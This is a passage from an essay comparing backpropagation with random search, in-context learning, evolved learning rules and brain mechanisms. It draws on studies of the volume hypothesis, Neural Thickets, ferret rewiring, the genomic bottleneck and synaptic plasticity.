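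Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that real networks are like this. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the idea on two-way classification tasks, such as sorting images or film reviews. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network and counted how often training produced each set of answers to the test questions. They compared these counts with Bayesian sampling, which here means drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. The two sets of probabilities were very close, even though some sets of answers were hundreds of orders of magnitude more probable than others. However, the researchers could not draw enough random networks to measure the Bayesian probabilities directly, so they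 estimated them with a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues named the volume hypothesis and tested it directly. Their simplest method, Guess and Check, draws random weights until the network fits the training data. With very few training examples, it and other gradient-free methods did about as well as gradient descent.

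This result depended on the choice of starting weights. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, each of which had learned to tell 0 from 7 using 16 images. With the starting weights that Chiang's group had used, guessing scored 82.8% on new images and gradient descent 83.6%. But those weights were too large and made the network's outputs so big that the loss was tiny as soon as all 16 images were classified correctly, so the gradients almost vanished and training stalled. With properly scaled starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guessing's score did not change. Making the networks wider also improved gradient descent but not guessing.

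Guess and Check cannot go much beyond this. A random function labels 16 two-way examples correctly one time in 65,536, and 32 examples about one time in four billion. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a cleverer method from statistical physics. A random walk flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often, and the amount of steering needed reveals how many weight settings have each combination. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each limited to two values, and the longest runs took more than 600 hours. The results for the smallest network on handwritten digits, in percent correct on new images, were:

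| Training images | Typical network that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |

More data rules out more of the bad settings, so the typical fit improves and gradient descent improves on it by less. The gap generally shrank in the other networks too, though it never closed. In other physics-based estimates, which used larger datasets, the typical fitting network did as well as gradient descent or better. Pakman and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree mainly because they used different amounts of data.

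Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues studied matrix factorization, where a network fills in a table of numbers from a few measurements. They proved that guessing gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data, and improves as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments, so in at least some cases the search method determines whether a network generalizes.

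The volume hypothesis may still be roughly right for large networks with plenty of data. But it would not make backpropagation replaceable in practice, because it describes only networks that already fit the data, and finding such a network takes most of the computation. Language models also usually train on more text than they can fit perfectly, so the choice among perfect fits that these experiments measure rarely arises for them. A language model has billions of dimensions to search, and *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025), a review of optimization methods, calls pure random search ineffective when there are many dimensions.

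### Random guessing around a trained model

Random guessing in billions of dimensions does seem to work in one case, when it starts from a language model that has already learned from text. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 copies of such a model, added a little random noise to every weight of each copy, and scored the copies on 200 practice questions. The best 50 then voted on the answer to each new question, and none of these steps computed a gradient.

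They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation, and with evolution strategies, giving each method about the same training compute. These are the scores, in percent, for OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion weights:

| Task | Starting model | PPO | GRPO | Random guessing with 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
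| School math | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 89.5 |
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
| Olympiad math | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 35.4 |
| Short programs | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 |
| Putting stories in order | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Classifying chemical reactions | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 |

Gan and Isola explain this by what surrounds the trained weights. Settings that improve a given task are rare around a small model's weights but dense around a large model's. On school math, the share of random changes that did no harm rose from 0% in a model with half a billion weights to 64% in one with 32 billion. Different changes helped different tasks, which is why voting works. They write that once a model is in this state, "it doesn't matter much which method you use".

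The comparison favors random guessing, which voted over 50 answers to each question while PPO and GRPO gave only one. When the other methods also used voting, they reached about 79% on the arithmetic puzzles. Some of the improvement was only in formatting. In a smaller model, 19 percentage points of the score on school math came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12 points came from questions it had answered incorrectly.

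Dufour, Gardès and colleagues posed a more serious challenge in October 2026, in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They reproduced the gains and then got similar ones without changing the weights. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score. Each of their "copies" was the same frozen model with a fixed set of random numbers added to those scores at every step, so that it slightly favored some tokens over others. Selection and voting worked as before. On competition math, this raised OLMo 3 from 63.3% to 81.3% with 1,000 guesses, while changing all the weights gave 74.7% with 1,000 guesses and 80.7% with 5,000. Asking the unmodified model many times and taking a vote gave 77.7%.

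Most of the gain in reasoning seems to come from collecting varied answers from a model that can already solve many of the problems, filtering out the worst sources and taking a vote. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure near the trained weights, and they tested no model with more than seven billion weights. But if a frozen model can do as well, the experiment is poor evidence that random search can teach a network anything new.

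This result is not evidence that random search could have produced the model. The same procedure scored close to zero when Gan and Isola started from untrained weights, and it failed to improve a pretrained model with 0.1 billion weights. The search also takes far less computation than pretraining. It generates a million answers of at most 1,024 tokens each, which requires up to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations for a model of this size. OLMo 3 was first trained on about six trillion tokens, which took roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations at six per weight per token. Pretraining with backpropagation therefore accounted for more than 99.99% of the total computation.

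Even near trained weights, some searches are more efficient than others. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, looked for one good model instead of using a vote among 50, because each extra model adds computation to every answer. They used the scores so far to predict where to look next. With 200 evaluations, this matched or beat 1,000 random guesses in most of their tests, although many of the differences were small. On competition math, it found models that did well on the practice questions but slightly worse than the original model on new ones.

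### Learning without changing any weights

Trained language models can also learn without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt gives a few words in an invented code with their translations, and then a new word in the same code, a good model will often work out the code and translate the new word. It won't retain the code in the next conversation. Backpropagation trained the network, but this learning takes place in the network's activity as it processes the prompt.

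One theory is that the network runs something like gradient descent as it reads. This is less strange than it sounds. Transformers work by attention, in which each position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, giving more weight to those that match what it is looking for. Take a prompt with two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by the input 3. A learner that predicts w × input, starts from w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent at a rate of 0.2 gets

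w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

and predicts 2 × 3 = 6. Now let an attention layer compare the new input with each old input by multiplying them, and use the results to weight the old answers:

prediction = 0.2 × [(1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4] = 6

The attention layer computes the same sums in a different order, so it takes a step of gradient descent on the examples without storing w.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues published a more general form of this construction in 2022. They also trained small transformers to predict well on a stream of random problems of this kind, each with a new hidden rule, without specifying gradient descent as the method. A network with one simplified attention layer learned to make nearly the same predictions as a single step of gradient descent, and deeper networks resembled several steps of an improved version of gradient descent.

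It is much less clear whether real language models do this. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi pointed out in 2023 that the small networks had trained only on such problems, whereas language models train on ordinary text and use a more complicated form of attention. They also found that reordering the examples often changes a language model's answer, though it would not change the result of a gradient step on the same batch. In LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, putting examples in the prompt changed the output in different ways than training on them did.

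In some cases the model may learn hardly anything from the examples in its prompt. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones often reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that the examples mainly helped the model recognize a task it had already learned in training. Later experiments showed that larger models can follow labels that contradict their training, so recognition doesn't explain every case.

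A slow outer rule can build a network that contains a different, faster learner, and much of what we would call the system's intelligence may lie in the inner one. This is true whether or not the inner learner uses gradient descent. Researchers at DeepMind proposed in 2018 that the brain works this way too, with slow changes at synapses training the prefrontal cortex to adapt quickly through its activity alone. If so, the two kinds of learning need not follow the same rule. But something still has to build the inner learner, and every large language model so far has relied on backpropagation for this.

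### Letting a search choose the rule

If the learning rule were just a human habit, an automatic search given no information about neural networks might find a different rule. In 2020 Esteban Real, Chen Liang, David So and Quoc Le of Google ran such a search, called AutoML-Zero. Each candidate was a short program in three parts. One part set up the memory, one made a prediction from an input, and one changed the memory after receiving the right answer. The programs could use about 65 basic mathematical operations, which did not include derivatives.

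The search began with empty programs. It repeatedly copied a good program, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program. Perhaps only one program in 10¹² was useful even for very easy tasks, but the search found linear models and then networks with two layers of weights that learned by backpropagation. On small image tasks, it added refinements that engineers also use, such as averaging the weights over time and rescaling the gradient. With very little data, it produced a way of adding noise that resembles a standard method for preventing memorization.

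This is evidence that researchers have a reason beyond habit to use backpropagation. The search could easily have ended with a Hebbian update, which takes fewer instructions, but programs that used gradients learned better.

But the search space also made backpropagation unusually easy to find. It offered almost exactly the pieces that the backward pass needs: matrices, a way to read a matrix in the opposite direction, and an operation that multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. Any part of a program could read any part of its memory, so weight transport, the main objection to backpropagation in the brain, was no obstacle. The researchers had also put the prediction and the correction in separate phases. A search limited to signals available at each synapse might have found a different rule, perhaps something like the two-signal rule that evolved in the MIT group's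 small networks. And with only two layers of weights, the error has to travel back just one step. There is also a mathematical reason to expect gradients, since a wide class of rules that reliably lower the loss can be rewritten as natural gradient descent.

Later searches have mostly assumed that learning would use gradients. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a machine had discovered a reinforcement learning rule that beat all existing ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games. It also worked well on games not used in the discovery. The rule was a neural network that took in an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and produced targets for its next actions and predictions. Backpropagation still computed how to change the agent's weights to meet those targets, and it trained the rule too. The discovery therefore automated the choice of targets,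 which people used to design by hand, but left credit assignment unchanged.

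## Whether intelligence comes from one mechanism or many

Even if every synapse in the brain followed the same learning rule, intelligence might not come from a single mechanism. One rule could train a single general-purpose network, or it could tune hundreds of specialized circuits that evolution had already laid out. Several rules could also combine to produce one general ability. Neuroscientists have found different rules even within one neuron. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on LessWrong, contrasts two views. In one, the brain is mostly a general learner that acquires its skills from experience. In the other, which the essay calls evolved modularity and associates with evolutionary psychology, natural selection built separate mechanisms for separate problems.

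### Nielsen's argument from the genome

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, makes the best-known case for a single mechanism in its appendix, *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* He starts with the history of science. Planets, comets and tides seemed to have little in common in the 16th century, but Newton later explained them all with one law of gravitation. A few rules of quantum mechanics explain the periodic table, and natural selection explains the diversity of life. Nielsen argues that the apparent variety of human thought is likewise a poor reason to rule out a simple explanation.

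These examples are all successes, so we can't learn from them how often such hopes fail. Natural selection also partly supports the other side. It is a single principle, but it produced livers, eyes and immune systems, and physiologists still have to work out how each one works. Intelligence could likewise have a simple origin and many working parts.

Nielsen's second argument is arithmetic:

- Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, out of roughly three billion.
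- Each base pair is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the difference comes to 250 million bits.
- Nobody knows how much of the difference concerns the brain. Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits.
- English text carries about one bit per letter, so this is equivalent to about 25 million words, or 30 copies of the King James Bible.

A list of the brain's connections would be longer. Nielsen estimates that storing ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections would take 70 quadrillion bits, about 560 million times as much. The genes must therefore specify a broad architecture and some basic principles instead. Nielsen thinks a group of specialists could come to understand 30 Bibles' worth of such information.

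The estimate is rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the details. The difference between the species is larger in newer, more complete ape genomes, and even a tenfold increase would leave it more than 50 million times too small. More seriously, the figure covers only what separates us from chimpanzees, which are already remarkable thinkers. Nielsen acknowledges this but guesses that the most interesting principles lie in that difference. Even the whole genome, though, would be about 12 million times too small.

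### A uniform cortex

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, found that neurons stacked in a narrow vertical column of the cortex tend to respond to the same kind of touch. He later proposed that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit, and that areas for vision and hearing differ mainly in what they connect to. *Thinking Required* (Rocki, 2015) traces the theory of a single learning algorithm to this discovery. It also mentions a rival theory, in which the circuits look alike but do very different jobs. Researchers can't tell which theory is right from anatomy alone, because two pieces of tissue can look the same under a microscope and still differ in chemistry and synaptic strength.

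Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, defends a qualified version of Mountcastle's idea in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. Most of the cortex has three to six layers, though some areas have more, and areas also differ in layer thickness, neuron shape and long-range wiring. Byrnes compares these differences to the settings of a single algorithm. His evidence is that three-layer cortex changes gradually into six-layer cortex. A programmer could gradually shrink some layers of a neural network and still have a network that learns, but could not turn one program into an unrelated one in small steps while keeping it useful throughout. This evidence is suggestive, but chemical gradients in the embryo might produce smooth transitions in anatomy regardless of what the tissue computes.

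In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. He cites the human cortex as proof that it exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, the whole brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had any obvious connection to survival on the African savannah. This range would be surprising if the brain were a collection of tools for ancestral problems.

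The argument is good evidence that the brain has some very general ability, but weaker evidence that the ability comes from one mechanism. A dozen mechanisms that work well together would also count as one design and could be just as versatile.

Byrnes believes that large language models lack this core and make up for it with enormous computing power and engineering. He guesses that a brain-like algorithm could reach human level on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. To the objection that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now, he replied that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude have since proved it, but his point that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time still holds. The proof does count against his expectation that language models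 would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a code editor. He also set the harder test of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post replied that language models also have a simple core that would fit in a 30-page guide, but still took many years of research and development. The commenter added that the brain seems far more complex than a language model. If so, a simple core might exist but be only a small part of what has to be built.

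### The rewired ferrets

The most famous evidence on this question is the ferret surgery mentioned earlier. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT published two papers on it in the same issue of *Nature* in April 2000. A day after the animals' birth, surgeons cut off the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for hearing. They also destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain region where many nerve fibers from the eyes usually end. Fibers from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex through its usual connections, still intact after the surgery.

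The first paper, *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000), examined how the rewiring affected the cortex. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neighboring neurons prefer similar angles. Together they form a map in which the preferred angle rotates around points called pinwheels. The researchers found a similar map in the rewired auditory cortex of the adult animals.

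| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' selectivity for angle | Sharp | About equally sharp |
| Pinwheels per square millimeter | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Regions preferring one angle | Smaller and regularly spaced | Larger and less regular |
| Clusters of long-range connections around a test site | 12 | 12 |

In a normal auditory cortex, the last figure is about four, so the new input had changed the wiring inside the cortex as well as its activity. But the map was cruder. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than the visual cortex.

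In the second paper, the researchers tested whether the ferrets could use this input to see. They rewired only one side of the brain and taught the ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light, showing the light to the normal side. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that a ferret that experienced this light as a sound should have gone the way it had learned for sounds. The ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though they saw less sharply than with normal vision.

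*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a further check showing that the response to light depended on the rewired auditory cortex. Destroying that cortex took away the response to light but left the response to sound, while destroying the visual thalamus on the rewired side made little difference to performance.

Makin and Krakauer still doubt that the auditory cortex had taken on a new function. Detecting a light doesn't require a map of angles, so the behavior didn't show that the animals used the map. Makin and Krakauer think the auditory and visual cortex had enough in common from the start for the auditory cortex to handle a simple visual task. Sur's group had suggested much the same, writing that primary sensory areas may perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

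This criticism doesn't rule out a common algorithm. If hearing and vision areas perform similar operations, Mountcastle was right about those two areas. But the experiments can't extend that conclusion to language or planning, and Makin and Krakauer argue that no part of the cortex can take on just any job, even early in life. Nielsen also calls the ferret experiments limited evidence because they tested only very basic vision.

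The ferret experiments also don't support backpropagation over other learning rules. In 1973 Christoph von der Malsburg showed in a simulation that a Hebbian rule, with no error signal, can organize neurons into groups that respond most strongly to similar angles.

### Minsky and the specialized circuits

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, rejected the search for a single principle. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large society of simple and very different processes, which he called agents. Nielsen quotes his answer to the question of what magical trick makes us intelligent: "The trick is that there is no trick." Minsky later supported this view by pointing out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures, many of which contribute to different mental activities. He thought everyday words like "intelligence" and "understanding"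 refer to complicated assemblies of machinery.

Nielsen also cites evidence from evolutionary psychology that people in all known cultures have music, dance, pronouns, swear words and a taboo on mother-son incest. Some researchers conclude that evolution wired in many specialized behaviors, each of which needs its own explanation. Nielsen replies that the differences between brain regions might all arise from common principles, much as gravity moves both comets and planets. That is possible, but Newton could calculate orbits from his law of gravity, and nobody has derived the brain's various circuits from one principle. Formal theories of ideal intelligence do start from a single principle, but they describe a perfect reasoner and don't explain why a brain has a cerebellum.

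The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is the clearest case of a circuit with its own way of learning. It contains about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of the brain's neurons. Many researchers think these cells perform pattern separation, which means mixing incoming signals in many different combinations before learning takes place.

For example, an animal might need to respond to a light or a tone but not to both at once. A neuron that only adds up weighted signals can't do this, because if each signal is enough to trigger a response, the two together are more than enough. Adding a cell that fires only when the light and the tone arrive together fixes this. If the light and the tone each have a weight of 1 and the new cell has a weight of −2, the total is 1 for either signal alone and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for both.

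Only the last set of weights has to be learned, and the error is available at the output. Backpropagation is therefore unnecessary, because no error has to travel back through a hidden layer. However, this design needs an enormous number of cells, most of whose combinations are useless for any given task. Byrnes suggests that evolution may have accepted this inefficiency because neurons can easily learn from errors in one layer, while passing errors back through several is at best complicated.

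The hippocampus and the basal ganglia also seem to be specialized. The hippocampus can store an event after a single experience. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select actions and learn from reward. Kenji Doya proposed in 1999 that the brain divides up the main types of machine learning, with the cerebellum learning from errors, the basal ganglia from rewards and the cortex from patterns in its input alone. Most neuroscientists would now consider this division too neat, but it fits the anatomy better than a single uniform learner does.

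A defender of one mechanism can answer that these structures help, but the cortex makes us intelligent. Byrnes points out that people born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold a job. Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus on both sides to surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he could hardly learn any new facts for the rest of his life. Whether his case supports one mechanism or several depends on whether intelligence includes the ability to remember what one has learned.

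### One learner with many goals

In 2016, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed a compromise in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, in which the brain may use a general learning method to pursue many specific goals. In their account, the brain adjusts itself to reduce cost functions, or losses. Evolution supplies many of these functions, which differ between brain areas and change as an animal grows up. The learning takes place within an architecture that has special structures for tasks such as storing memories and routing information.

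The main reason to expect many goals is that survival is a poor teaching signal. It comes late and gives almost no detail, and an animal that fails can't try again. More specific goals can guide learning much sooner. One of the paper's examples is how babies might learn to recognize hands. In 2012, Shimon Ullman and colleagues wrote a program with one built-in hint, to look for anything that sets a still object in motion. In ordinary videos, that is usually a hand. The program used these cases to learn what hands look like, then used hands to learn which way people were looking. Someone who saw only the finished skill might have thought the hand detector was inborn.

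Byrnes gives a similar, hypothetical example. A young bird might have an inborn sense of how a good song sounds without knowing how to sing one. It could then learn by trial and error, using that sense to judge its attempts. The song would be typical of the species, and natural selection would explain it, even though every bird had to learn it.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes Byrnes's version, in which the brain has two main parts. A learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and produces nothing useful until it has learned. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and supplies drives, reflexes and teaching signals. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to one that makes them run.

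A survey of cell types gives this division some support. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million nuclei from human brain cells by which genes were active, and found over 3,000 subtypes. Much of the variety was in evolutionarily older parts of the brain, including the brainstem, rather than in the cortex. We would expect roughly this pattern if much of the genome's limited space encoded many special-purpose steering circuits, while the learner reused a few designs.

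The proposal's inborn cost functions are also a natural source for the error signal that the MIT group's two-signal rule needs from outside the network. However, a theorist can invent a cost function to explain almost any behavior, so the theory becomes testable only when someone identifies the neurons that carry the signal. A system that learns from scratch also need not be simple. Byrnes notes that 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still fit his definition, although he doubts that the cortex is like that.

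### Innate wiring and the genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that most animal behavior is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning algorithms. Animals are born with highly structured brain wiring, which lets them learn very quickly from few examples. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists some behaviors that seem to need no practice, such as newly hatched turtles heading for the sea and mice reacting to a looming shadow.

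Nielsen and Zador both start from the calculation that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Nielsen takes this as a reason to look for a few general principles of thought. Zador argues that evolution has to compress the wiring through what he calls a "genomic bottleneck", so he looks for compact rules that build useful circuits before learning begins.

Rules for connecting neurons can be very short. A table of connections between two groups of 1,000 neurons has a million entries. A rule such as "connect strongly to neurons in the matching position, and more weakly the farther away they are" replaces the table with a formula and two or three numbers. Real neurons do something similar when they use the molecules on each other's surfaces to find their partners.

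Shuvaev and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with two artificial networks. A small "genomic" network generates the weights of a much larger one, which then performs the task. The researchers compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and before any training of their own, the resulting networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, the compressed wiring also helped networks learn new tasks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later variant in which the small network specifies a range of likely values for each weight instead of a single value, so each "individual" starts out slightly different.

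*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to memory. The network received a string of ones and zeros, one digit at a time, and had to output whether the last two digits contained an odd number of ones, then the last three, and so on up to 40. For each new length, the researchers added a module with the same internal wiring as the first. Only the connections from one module to the next and each module's output had to be learned.

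With 80 neurons in each of 39 modules, there are 38 × 80 × 80 = 243,200 connections between modules. The small network that generated them had about 3,000 adjustable numbers, a compression of roughly 80 to 1. Networks trained either way had to exceed 98% accuracy on each length before moving to the next. When the modules were small, the generated connections also withstood random damage better.

These tasks suit compression unusually well, because a network that can handle 20 digits needs only a little more of the same wiring to handle 21. The generated wiring was similar from module to module, whereas directly trained wiring was not. The researchers trained the small network with backpropagation rather than simulated evolution. So the experiment shows that a compact rule can build a working circuit, but it doesn't show that evolution would find the rule or that most of what brains do is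 this repetitive.

Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might differ completely from the brainstem. The turtle and the mouse could rely on brainstem circuits while their more flexible learning starts from scratch elsewhere in the brain. Experiments on newborns could help, but they are hard to interpret. Psychologists argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and flashing lights and bursts of music can also make newborns stick out their tongues. Even a real inborn ability would count against Byrnes's view only if the cortex, striatum or cerebellum produced it.

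### What the arithmetic leaves open

Nielsen's calculation rules out a genome that lists the brain's wiring, but a short description can still hold many separate mechanisms. A learning rule written in 30 lines of code, with 40 characters per line and eight bits per character, would take 9,600 bits. The 125 million bits Nielsen allows for the brain could hold about 13,000 such rules, and Minsky needed only hundreds. A small genome does favor designs that reuse the same parts. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that brains under this pressure will contain efficient, reusable modules, but a few such modules would still not amount to a single mechanism.

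The calculation also leaves out the machinery that reads the genome. DNA needs a living egg cell, already full of proteins and membranes, to turn it into an animal, and Hamidi and colleagues note that the self-organizing process of development contributes information of its own. A fair measure would include this information, just as a fair measure of a compressed file's contents would include the program needed to unpack it. This objection is stronger against a count of the whole genome than against Nielsen's comparison with chimpanzees. Human and chimpanzee eggs are probably very similar, so most of what the cell contributes cancels out. But the comparison then measures only what humans add to the intelligence chimpanzees already have.

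A short description also doesn't guarantee understanding. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses. Naming the two neurons at each synapse takes about 115,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million, so it has ample room to specify every connection. Researchers published the wiring diagram in 1986 but still can't predict most of the worm's behavior from it. People may be able to understand 125 million bits of principles, as Nielsen hopes, but the size of the number doesn't show that they can.

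### A thousand lines of code

Nielsen favored the idea of a simple algorithm, but he predicted that nobody would ever find a program of up to about a thousand lines that could think at least as well as a person. He thought AI research needed many powerful ideas rather than one, and he liked the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark that some of the promised advances might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Still, he thought researchers would discover more if they worked as though a simple algorithm existed.

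Programs that train small language models now fit well within his limit. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published nanoGPT, in which about 300 lines of Python define the network and about 300 more train it. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in about four days on eight graphics chips. In 2026 Karpathy released a version of about 200 lines that uses no outside machine-learning software and includes its own backpropagation. It trains on a list of names and then makes up new ones.

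These scripts contain the central learning method of today's language models, but they leave out most of what makes a model capable. nanoGPT relies on PyTorch, a software library with well over a million lines of code, to compute gradients and run the chips efficiently. The 200-line version does without PyTorch and is far too slow to train anything useful. The scripts list settings such as the learning rate as plain numbers and leave out the many failed training runs behind them. A leading model also needs software to coordinate thousands of chips, and a second stage of training with its own tasks and grading methods.

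The biggest omission is the training data. At 40 characters a line, 600 lines of code come to about 190,000 bits. The roughly 27 trillion words used to train Qwen3 come to about 135 trillion bits, using Nielsen's figures of five letters per word and one bit per letter. The text has about 700 million times as many bits as the program. Nielsen found a gap of about the same size between the genetic difference and the brain's wiring. The match is a coincidence, but in both cases a short description produces a huge network whose detail has to come from somewhere else. For the language model, nearly all of that detail comes from text that people wrote.

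Nielsen's prediction holds if the thousand lines have to include everything, since no complete system is anywhere near that short. If they only have to state how the system learns, he was probably too pessimistic. The model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis was built with the same general method, using much more data and engineering, though it does not yet match people at everything.

Even the short script combines several mechanisms, including attention, ordinary layers of neurons, a step that keeps activity within a reasonable range, and a method for adjusting learning rates. It uses backpropagation to train all the weights together. Training then creates many more mechanisms that appear nowhere in the code. In 2022, for example, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a trained language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict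 that whatever followed it will come next.

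## What experiments show about how brains learn

Neuroscientists can now watch single synapses and single dendrites (the branches where a neuron receives its inputs) while an animal learns. The main theories of how the brain learns predict different results for these observations.

If the cortex sends errors back as backpropagation does, each neuron should receive its own teaching signal, with a sign that depends on whether more activity from that neuron would reduce or increase the error. A signal broadcast to every neuron, such as a burst of dopamine after a reward, would lack this specificity. O'Reilly's temporal derivative theory predicts that synapses strengthen when activity rises over about 200 milliseconds and weaken when it falls. Prospective configuration predicts that neurons shift toward their new pattern of activity before any synapse changes. Purely Hebbian learning requires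 none of these effects and predicts that synapses strengthen most between neurons that are most active together.

### Rising and falling activity

Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the second prediction in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026), using slices of hippocampus from mice 16 to 18 days old. An electrode stimulated a bundle of fibers leading to one neuron, while a pipette injected current into that neuron.

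Each trial lasted 200 milliseconds. In the first half, which represented the prediction, the fibers fired at 25 or 50 pulses a second, and the neuron received a correspondingly weak or strong current. In the second half, which represented the outcome, the stimulation either stayed at the same level or switched to the other. The researchers ran ten trials, with 400-millisecond pauses between them, then tracked the neuron's response to test pulses for up to 45 minutes.

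The theory's rule is

change in weight ∝ (sender × receiver, outcome) − (sender × receiver, prediction)

If the low level is 1 and the high level is 2, a rise gives 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, a fall gives −3, and steady activity gives 0. A simple Hebbian rule would add the two products instead of subtracting them. The table compares both rules' predictions with the response 30 to 35 minutes later, shown as a percentage of the original response with standard errors.

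| Activity | Temporal derivative | Hebbian sum | Measured response | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | +3 | 5 | 142 ± 15 | 12 |
| High, then low | −3 | 5 | 73 ± 10 | 18 |
| Low throughout | 0 | 2 | 112 ± 15 | 12 |
| High throughout | 0 | 8 | 109 ± 8 | 11 |

The first two rows are the most convincing because both conditions used the same stimulation in a different order, and the synapses changed in opposite directions. The evidence that steady activity does nothing is weaker. The response after rising activity was 33 points higher than after steady high activity, but the standard error of that difference is about 17 points, so the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Steady high activity could still have had a modest Hebbian effect.

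The experiment had other limits. The neuron often fired less than the injected current should have made it fire, so the rising and falling conditions matched in current but perhaps not in spikes. The sender and receiver always changed together, so the experiment couldn't show whether a change in the receiver alone would be enough, as it should be if the change carries an error. Every trial ended in silence, so it couldn't show what would stop a synapse from learning in reverse when the next prediction begins.

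Jang and colleagues found a synapse that could use an error carried by a change in activity. They call the results critical support for the idea that the neocortex learns by backpropagation, which goes too far. The tissue came from the hippocampus, and nothing in the slice made a prediction or learned a task. The results don't show whether the cortex produces such errors, and equilibrium propagation could use the same kind of synapse.

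### Teaching signals in dendrites

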